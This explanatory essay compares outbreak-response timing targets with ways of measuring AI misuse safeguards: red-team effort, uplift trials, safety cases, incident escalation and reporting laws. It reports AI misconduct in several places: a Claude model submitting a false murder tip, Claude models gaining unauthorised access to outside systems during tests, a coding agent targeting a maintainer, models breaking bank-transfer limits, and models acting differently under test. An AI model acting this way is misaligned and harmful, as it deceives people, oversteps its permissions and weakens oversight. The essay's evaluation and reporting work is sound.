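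Uganda's outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, shows how much the choice can matter. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, set the date of emergence at 8 May 2026, when the earliest confirmed case crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A community leader alerted Uganda's health ministry on 14 May, and staff completed the last early action on 16 May. Uganda therefore met all three targets, taking six days to detect the outbreak, less than one to notify and two to respond.

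In Congo, however, the first known patient developed symptoms on 25 April and a laboratory confirmed the virus on 14 May, 19 days later, according to Outlook India's *Why Is DR Congo's Latest Ebola Outbreak So Deadly*, although the article says WHO described the gap as four weeks. The true gap may be longer still, since Gale and Kavanagh's *Rare Ebola virus strain with no approved vaccine kills dozens in Congo* reports that the outbreak's size on discovery suggested weeks of unnoticed spread. Counting from the border crossing is a fair way to judge Uganda's officials, who could not examine patients in Congo, but a poor measure of how quickly the region noticed the virus.

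The rules for the response also leave room for judgement. If nobody knows when an action took place, officials use the latest date they do have. For example, if a laboratory confirms the cause on day 5 and nobody records when the public information campaign began, the response counts as complete on day 5, even if the campaign started on day 20. Officials, who are often scoring their own work, can also exclude an action that was not needed early on. The 7-1-7 Alliance gives the example of an action taken on day 30. If it should have happened earlier, the response took 30 days, but if it became necessary only later, the response might have taken five.

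Some diseases don't fit the definitions well. In Thailand, officials treat the diagnosis of ordinary tuberculosis as the date of detection, but identifying the extensively drug-resistant form takes another 3 to 12 weeks of laboratory culture, so they cannot report it within a day of detection, however well everyone works. Staff told Watakulsin and colleagues that they were often unsure how to determine the dates of emergence and detection.

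The target's supporters answer that it is mainly meant to help health systems improve. On this view, a rough date is good enough if it leads officials to the cause of a delay. They defend a single target for all infectious diseases as simple and easy to communicate, and suggest breaking down the results by disease where the differences matter. Bochner and colleagues also recommend recording dates as events unfold, which should reduce the guesswork. Uganda had begun to do this for 13 of its 42 events, and officials reviewed those 13 at national meetings within days of detection. But the review of the 2026 outbreak took place eight weeks after Uganda declared it, because the organisers did not want to distract staff from controlling the outbreak.

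This defence is weaker for a measure that affects funding than for a learning tool. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* advises that assessment works best when it is honest and non-punitive, but also lists accountability among the target's uses. An agency whose grant depends on the score has a reason to choose a later date of emergence. Having an outside auditor check a sample of the dates would reduce this problem.

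### Whether speed saves lives

The growth calculation gives strong reason to expect that faster responses save lives, but the direct evidence that meeting the 7-1-7 target saves lives is mostly case histories. By 8 July 2026, Uganda had 20 confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus, 15 from Congo and five from spread within Uganda. Kayiwa and colleagues take the small number of local infections as a sign that speed reduced transmission. By contrast, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths in Congo by 6 October.

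Speed probably contributed to this difference, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. The affected part of Congo has armed groups, poor roads and crowded mining camps. Uganda had nearly two decades of experience with related viruses, trained teams and an 84-bed treatment unit. These could have limited the outbreak even if detection had taken a few more days.

*Widespread adoption of 7-1-7 in Uganda leads to rapid improvement*, by Resolve to Save Lives, which hosts the Alliance, describes a district that confirmed 24 cases in a 2024 measles outbreak. After officials dealt with the bottlenecks, the district met the target in an outbreak of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and confirmed only one case. But measles is far more contagious, so the second outbreak would probably have been smaller anyway.

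Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that the link between speed and illness and death needs testing, and propose to study it. A simple comparison of fast and slow responses could understate or exaggerate the benefit of speed. Doctors may notice a frightening disease sooner, which would make fast detection appear to go with more deaths. Conflict can delay a response and also make an outbreak deadlier, which would make speed look more beneficial than it is. A better test would give randomly chosen districts a rapid emergency fund like Nigeria's and compare the size of their later outbreaks with those in other districts.

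The target also covers only the early phase of an outbreak, so it does not measure prevention, vaccine development or the ability to sustain a response for months. The 7-1-7 Alliance says the designers deliberately left out later actions because these vary too much between outbreaks. A country could therefore meet the target and still lose many people in a long pandemic.

### Scores of capacity on paper

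The main alternative is to score what a country has in place. WHO's Joint External Evaluation does this with 49 indicators, each scored from 1 to 5. The first Global Health Security Index, published in 2019, ranked 195 countries on preparedness for epidemics and put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both countries later had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries, which made many people doubt the Index.

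Recorded deaths are a poor test of preparedness, however, because they also depend on how old a population is and what share of deaths officials record. Suppose COVID-19 infects 20% of the people in each of two countries, and kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of the rest. A country where 20% of people are over 65 would have 2,160 deaths per million. One where 3% are over 65 would have 494, and if its officials recorded only a quarter of them, its official figure would be about 124. The older country's recorded death rate would be about 17 times as high, although the virus spread equally in both. Richer countries tend to have older populations, better records and higher scores on the Index, so a raw comparison can make preparedness look useless or harmful.

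Researchers who tried to correct for this reached different conclusions. In a 2022 Lancet paper, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries using estimates of total infections, including unreported ones. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Age structure explained nearly half of the variation in that share. Trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

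Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop the Index, reached the opposite conclusion in BMJ Global Health in 2023. They used age-adjusted excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, even after adjusting for income. Excess deaths are a better outcome measure than reported deaths, but many poor countries do not register most deaths, so researchers have to estimate the excess with models. The two studies also measured different things, since excess deaths depend on both how many people caught the virus and how many of them died. Together, the studies give good reason to reject the raw comparison, but it remains uncertain how much the Index can predict.

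Capacity and speed also overlap more than the debate suggests. Bochner and colleagues compared the 291 bottlenecks and enablers in their study with the Joint External Evaluation and found that 85% corresponded to one of its indicators. Of those they could score, 81% required a capacity score of 4 or 5. The assessment therefore covers most of what helps or delays a response, but it misses some important obstacles, such as armed conflict, poor mobile coverage and low public trust.

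The 7-1-7 Alliance presents its target as a complement to these scores. Timing real outbreaks can show that a well-equipped laboratory returns results too late. But a country that has never faced a particular threat has no real responses to time, so its officials have to rely on capacity scores and exercises, which they can time in the same way.

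## From tests of AI safeguards to estimates of harm

AI developers who try to prevent catastrophic misuse have almost no real events to time or count. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that nobody had yet used AI to carry one out. A year without an attack may also mean only that nobody tried. Developers therefore rely on intermediate indicators, some much closer to the harm than others.

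| Level | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A written safety framework | Whether the safeguards work |
| Process | Share of harmful requests refused | Whether a determined person could still get an answer |
| Process | Time or money needed to defeat a safeguard | Whether the cost would make a misuser give up |
| Uplift | Change in what people can do with the system | Whether anyone would try it outside the test |
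| Final outcome | Realised harm | What would have happened without the safeguard |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published frameworks that tie model releases to risk thresholds. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that these companies differ substantially in how they define and test the thresholds, so readers can't tell much about how safe a model is from the fact that its developer has a framework.

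Refusal rates are easy to measure, but two models could refuse the same share of a fixed list of requests and differ greatly in how well they withstand a skilled attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, therefore also measures the effort an attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to defeat safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much money an attack costs. Safeguards held on two of the four models tested, and defeating those on the other two cost under $300 each.

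### The UK principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so with the model. The developer should also say which misusers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users off it, and some maintain the others as new attacks appear.
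3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from expert attackers, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because safeguards that work at release may fail later.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and show the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it.

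A developer could follow all five steps, find that experts need 50 hours to defeat a safeguard, and still not know whether that is enough to make the model safe to release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises one possible way to decide, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) develop in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

### Measuring the effort

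A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rely on a model's inability to do harm from cases that rely on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues write a safeguards case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm added by the assistant is below some threshold, such as a number of deaths per year.

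Specialists in the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. A team of testers then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates them.

Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and each hypothetical ban adds time to their score. A second team estimates how long a banned user would need to regain access, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

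The estimate is reliable only if the testers are motivated to find weaknesses. An employee who owns shares in the company might prefer not to find a weakness that delays a release. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose hiring skilled outsiders without shares, paying them a bonus for success and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. The testers should be more capable than the novices they represent, since the test would otherwise overestimate the effort a misuser needs.

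### From effort to expected harm

The next step is a model that converts effort into harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the expected harm from a success, p(t) the probability that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long misusers are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer estimates R without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. Safeguards enter through p(t). Suppose a misuser makes Q requests a month and needs E(r) months to get past the safeguards for r requests. Then

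p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The misuser makes the same progress as before but takes E(r) longer. The assistant's contribution to risk is R with the protected assistant minus R without an assistant.

In a simple invented version, nobody can succeed before finishing a fixed amount of work, and those who finish have a 10% chance. The formula then reduces to

expected deaths per year = attempts × chance of persisting × chance of success × deaths per success

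Suppose 20 people a year begin an attempt, half of those still trying give up every three months, and a success kills 500 people.

| | Time needed | Chance of persisting | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 24 months | 0.39% | 3.9 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 months | 6.25% | 62.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 12 months, plus 6 to defeat them | 1.56% | 15.6 |

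The assistant adds about 58.6 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 11.7 with them, so the safeguards prevent 80% of the added harm. This reduction would be hard to detect by counting attacks. The chance of a decade without a successful attack is 73% with the safeguards and 29% without them, so such a decade would be only modest evidence that the safeguards work.

The next table shows how the 11.7 added deaths change if one input is half or twice as large.

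| Input | Halved | As above | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, chance of success or deaths per success | 5.9 | 11.7 | 23.4 |
| Time to defeat the safeguards (6 months) | 27.3 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Time to do the work with the assistant (12 months) | 58.6 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Time in which half of misusers give up (3 months) | 0.2 | 11.7 | 62.5 |

The zeros are cases in which using the assistant would save the misuser no time. Misusers' patience matters most, because the chance of persisting depends on it exponentially. Between the lowest and highest values for patience, the added harm grows about 270-fold. The share of added harm that the safeguards prevent varies much less, from 94% to 67%. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that its safeguards prevent most of the added harm, but have little idea whether the remainder is below its threshold.

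In this model, the effect of the 40-fold difference in effort that the Institute found depends on how the absolute delay compares with the time people are willing to spend. If the effort rose from one hour to 40, a misuser would lose about a working week, and in this example only 5% more would give up. If it rose from one week to 40 weeks, 87.5% more would give up. The same applies to money. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 available, and a safeguard that can be bypassed for $300 would not deter many people with that budget.

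### Which inputs are measured

The time needed to defeat the safeguards is the best-measured input. The estimate of the time saved by an unprotected assistant comes partly from tests of its capabilities and partly from judgement. The developer surveys experts for the rest: how many people try, how long they persist, how often they would succeed without the assistant and how much harm a success does. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction about both the number of attempts and the deaths per success, the 11.7 added deaths could be anything from 0.12 to 1,170, and more testing of the safeguards would not narrow that range.

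Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. One is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the assistant made an attack seem feasible and 40 people a year tried instead of 20, the protected assistant would add 27.3 deaths, not 11.7. This is the same problem as a treatment that affects deaths without changing the surrogate. Another is that attempts are independent, but one person might publish a method that defeats the safeguards for everyone.

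The estimated harm also depends on the choice of baseline. If a rival's equally capable assistant is already available and its safeguards are easy to defeat, misusers need only about 12 months whether or not the developer releases its own. Because the rival's safeguards are weak, the new assistant adds no harm by this calculation and the developer can pass its own test, even though expected deaths are 62.5 a year.

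Because safeguards can fail, the safety case also depends on what the developer does after release. Testers continue their work and watch for newly published methods of bypassing the safeguards, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because misusers still had months of work to do, so a response within a month was soon enough. They concede that a month would be too long for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

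Much of the remaining evidence in the safety case is also expert assessment, including the evidence that the test requests are representative and that the developer has found every important route to harm. The case also depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in use, which a model that recognises tests may not do.

### Testing what people can do

Refusal rates describe a model's answers, but harm depends on what people do with those answers. People may find refused information elsewhere, or may be unable to use an answer they get. An uplift study accounts for both possibilities by comparing what people achieve with AI and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert attacks on safeguards usually end when the model produces harmful content, and rarely include such a comparison.

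Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found a large gap between the two kinds of evidence. They asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without an unreleased AI model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which were AI-assisted. They gave top ratings for instruction to between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon. But the model met the study's standard for material uplift for only one of the four types. The developer then added safeguards for that type, and the model no longer met the standard when retested.

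Nobody carried out these plans, so the grades are predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the research group Active Site, came closer to testing real performance. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) instead gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer.

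| Study | Task | Comparison | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Practical laboratory work | Random assignment | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without; pooled estimate for a typical task, 1.42 times the success rate (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems on a computer | Random for 47 people; 10 others alternated between conditions | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
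| AI Security Institute | Writing laboratory protocols | AI against internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) |

The effect was large on computer tasks but small or absent in laboratory work, which is closer to the harm. An evaluator who used the computer tasks as a surrogate would probably have overestimated what novices could do in practice with mid-2025 models.

However, the laboratory trial was too small to determine whether AI helps. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. By the formula that Lilford and colleagues use, a trial of this size has 80% power only if AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a 1.42-fold increase would take about 1,500 people in each group. The participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests some benefit. The trial is stronger evidence against a very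 large effect, because the interval for the pooled estimate ends well below a fivefold increase, the smallest effect that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies to detect.

The result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks in November 2026. Nearly half of the people with AI whom the original study recorded as having prepared correctly for one task had prepared wrongly, often because of the models' advice. Several of those mistakes no longer occur with 2026 models. Some of the protection against misuse that had seemed to come from a lack of hands-on skill therefore came from bad advice, which better models can remove.

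Trials may underestimate the risk even for the models they test. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that participants may take time to learn to use AI well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. A misuser with months to practise might do better than the volunteers in either study. But Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and models without the usual safety filters, advantages that a misuser might not have.

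Researchers disagree about how much evidence of uplift to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which guards against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous effect worse than a false alarm, and recommend the usual 0.05 with at least 95% power. Each standard alone requires about 70% more participants than the usual combination of 0.05 and 80% power, and meeting both requires two and a half times as many. If a study can't recruit enough participants to meet both, a significance level of 0.05 seems better for deciding whether to add a safeguard, since removing an unnecessary safeguard is usually easier than undoing an attack.

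Vaccaro and colleagues would express uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model makes something newly possible. But in a small study, the control group could easily have no successes by chance. If 5% of people can succeed without AI, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a control group of 20 will.

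A study also needs many participants to observe rare successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that a study looking for successes that occur 1% of the time should give AI to at least 100 people. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people, by the rule of three.

Researchers also can't ethically ask people to build weapons, so they must use safer tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, and suggest requiring an R² above 0.25. That threshold is low, since oncologists came to doubt a surrogate whose R² had fallen to 0.46, and they could at least check how well it predicted deaths.

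### From small tests to millions of uses

A developer can test only a tiny fraction of the requests that its users will make. Suppose a model refuses all 10,000 harmful requests in a test. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users make ten million such requests a year, the model could answer 3,000 of them. To bring that limit down to one answer a year, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

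*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can forecast failures before any occur in testing. It estimates the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, then measures how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the largest is 1 in 10 million among 100 queries, 1 in a million among 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continued, ten million queries would include one that produced the behaviour 1 time in 100. A developer could then strengthen the model before release.

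Their forecasts worked for volumes up to 1,000 times larger than the test, so a developer that expects billions of requests would still need to test millions. Such forecasts also require the test queries to resemble later ones. Ordinary users' queries might, but misusers search deliberately for weaknesses and share what they find, so their successes would be more frequent and come in clusters.

The number of failures also depends on how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose the formula

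failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

One older model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the formula gives about 69 failures per million queries for hate and 11 for self-harm. Such estimates are useful for common harms but much less so for catastrophic misuse, where one patient person matters more than a million idle questions and getting an answer is still several steps short of carrying out an attack.

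### Weak links to harm

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models). They found that 81% covered only risks that the designers had specified in advance, and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing thousands of mildly offensive requests while becoming more dangerous in the few severe cases. Vaccaro and colleagues add that safety benchmark scores often rise because models become more capable, which lets developers present gains in capability as gains in safety.

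The best argument for benchmarks is that they are quick, cheap to repeat and good at showing whether an update has broken something. Like waiting times on a maternity ward, they can help the people running a system even if they do not predict deaths. Capability benchmarks could also once rule out some risks, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. A METR author observes that this argument stopped working for biology when models began to outscore experts.

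The same author proposes running uplift trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, since four new leading models appeared during Active Site's trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark. But this plan suits only models that a developer can still restrict after release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This is a surrogate index for AI models, and it would need many more trials than anyone has run, because a regression on five trials and five benchmarks could fit the past results perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones.

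Another criticism is that capability tests show only what testers managed to get a model to do. In December 2026, two OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the Institute's hardest simulated cyberattack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the Institute's warning that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so success in the test does not mean that someone misusing the models would succeed against a real company.

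Tests of safeguards can also underestimate risk, because a more skilled attacker might need less time than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues propose using testers who are better than the expected misusers and continuing to search after release. They also warn that overly cautious evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden developers for no benefit. A lower bound on capability is still enough to justify adding a safeguard, but not removing one.

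## Counting AI incidents, near misses and widespread harm

Once an AI system is in use, its developer can also learn from what goes wrong. Real use produces far more events than any test, but somebody has to notice each one and recognise that it matters. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database, an early public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems in use. They wanted developers to report near misses as well, which the database left out.

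### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A reporting scheme needs rules for deciding which incidents to escalate, meaning to pass on to somebody who can act. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of rules and tried them on ten incidents. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses?
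3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or a developer's loss of control? If so, the assessor escalates it at once, whether or not any harm has followed.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
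6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can learn from it, or discards it. For each of the ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues asked at which step the rules would have triggered and what evidence available at the time would have triggered them. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

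| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; websites that planted disinformation for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | A database that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left exposed; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
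| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed AI involvement; reported military use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The rules worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well for harms that build up from many small events, because nobody can say whether a user's distress would have occurred without one particular conversation. Treating all the deepfakes as one cluster, and all the psychological harm as another, was meant to solve this. Gomez and colleagues report that both clusters then escalated on severity, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add categories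 together. The two escalations therefore seem to depend on the assessors' view that the harm was severe rather than on the rules as written.

The exercise also can't show how many incidents the rules would miss in practice. The people who wrote the rules judged the results themselves, with no independent verdict on which incidents deserved escalation. All ten incidents were already public, so the list could not include incidents that were not yet public, which are the most likely to be missed.

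### Laws that wait for harm

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some developers to report incidents. The table summarises how Gomez and colleagues read the two laws as of April 2026.

| | EU AI Act ("serious incident") | SB 53 ("critical safety incident") |
|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights | Yes, unless a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls |
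| How severe must it be? | "Serious", with no threshold that developers can measure | For the largest harms, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Do small, related harms add up? | No working rule | No |

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A thief might use the weights in an attack a year after stealing them. The developer would know about the theft but might never learn of the attack. By contrast, a country must notify WHO of a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

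Developers can often see the dangerous act but not the harm, because the act happens on their systems and the harm happens somewhere else. A company might find in its logs that its model explained how to grow a pathogen. Months later, a hospital might treat the victims without knowing that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry. They see it as an argument for mandatory reporting, since developers hold most of the evidence and have the least incentive to share it. They would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

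The ricin case suggests a problem with their version of this rule. Help with such a weapon should trigger immediate escalation at the third step, but an assessor first has to establish that AI was a cause. They discarded the case, apparently because nobody had confirmed this. The developer's logs may be the only way to find out whether AI was a cause, so it would make sense to ask for them before discarding any suspected weapons case.

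The laws can also miss harm that is large only in total. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but Gomez and colleagues would score a single image at only 2 or 3 for severity. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", which they read to mean that 60 deaths after 60 separate conversations would not meet its threshold of 50. EU rules for the financial sector, by contrast, require firms to combine computing failures that share a root cause.

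Those financial rules also have thresholds that are easier to use. For example, a failure can qualify by affecting more than 100,000 clients or lasting more than 24 hours. The AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health" is too vague for a developer to check against its data. SB 53's figures are precise, but so high that they would exclude a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

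### Blocked attempts as near misses

If a safeguard blocks a dangerous action, no harm follows and neither law would normally require a report. But the attempt shows how much depends on the safeguard. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured such attempts in a simulated bank. They told two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, not to make any transfer over $1,000 or split a larger payment to get round the limit. They then made ordinary requests, such as moving $2,000 to correct an internal error. One version of the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and another recorded them but let them through.

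Llama never broke the rules when it could only reply in text, but it often did when it had access to the transfer tool. The researchers report that, in tasks that required some arithmetic first, it attempted a violation in 82% of runs and violations took effect in 41%.

They take the gap as a sign that blocked or failed actions conceal many attempts, but it may come from how they counted. Their design implies 50 runs of this kind in each version of the bank, and they report these figures out of 100. If Llama behaved the same way in both versions and tried to break the rules in 41 of the 50 runs in each, it tried in 82 of the 100, and only the 41 attempts in the permissive version took effect.

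In the version that blocked violations, an evaluator who counted only completed ones would have recorded little or no harm from a model that tried to break the rules about four times out of five. Pressure was not the main cause, since Llama also violated the rules in 63% of baseline runs. Mistral violated them in none of its baseline runs but in 76% of runs where the request described the transfer in ambiguous terms. These rates are weak evidence about current models, but attempts and effects can differ in any system with a safeguard.

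Suppose a model makes 1,000 prohibited attempts a month and its safeguard lets 1% through, causing ten violations. After an update it makes 5,000 attempts, but a better safeguard lets only 0.2% through. There are still ten violations a month, so realised harm has not changed. But if the safeguard stopped working for a day, about 167 attempts would get through, compared with about 33 before the update.

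As in a maternity ward, the term "near miss" should cover only events that would probably have ended in harm if nothing had stopped them. A blocked transfer of $1,001 hardly qualifies, but a blocked attempt to empty a customer's account does. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless actions, so the count can rise even if the model hasn't changed. Developers should therefore record what each blocked action would have done and when they changed the filter.

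Moltbook's exposed database was a clearer near miss. Security researchers got into it within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software use other people's accounts. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm at 2 or 3 but the potential harm at 4 or 5. They found no binding AI rules requiring developers to report near misses. Aviation investigators must examine near misses under a no-blame principle, which gives people less reason to hide them.

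### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the message's sender claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

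The dates in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* make it possible to time the case the way health agencies time outbreaks.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and stops the automated test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |

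Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The whole delay was closer to twelve weeks, and almost 90% of it passed before Anthropic discovered the incident. Notifying the police on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by nine days, whereas a weekly check of the test's transcripts could have shortened it by about two months. The nine days are harder to excuse, though, because Anthropic already knew what had happened.

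Even in this simple case, the date of detection is debatable. The website flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The 7-1-7 definition counts the first record in any system, so if the website flagged the tip on arrival, a literal reading would put detection on the first day. But the police did not know that an AI model had sent the tip until Anthropic told them. For AI incidents, a more useful detection date is when somebody who can stop the system learns what it did.

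Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That describes the outcome fairly, but the outcome depended on a spam filter the company did not control. If the filter had missed the tip, detectives might have spent time on a witness who did not exist. Because nobody was hurt, the case would probably not be reportable under either law.

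Long detection times are not unusual. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident dated from April, but the company did not begin reviewing transcripts until 23 July, so almost all the delay in detection came before the review. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.

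### Why reported incidents rise

Anthropic plans to disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts, so its reported incidents may well increase even if its models behave no worse. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected

In this invented example, exposure is the number of times an AI agent runs, and doubling any one of the three doubles the reports.

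| | Runs | Incidents per million runs | Share detected | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| More use | 200 million | 1 | 20% | 40 |
| More dangerous behaviour | 100 million | 2 | 20% | 40 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 1 | 40% | 40 |

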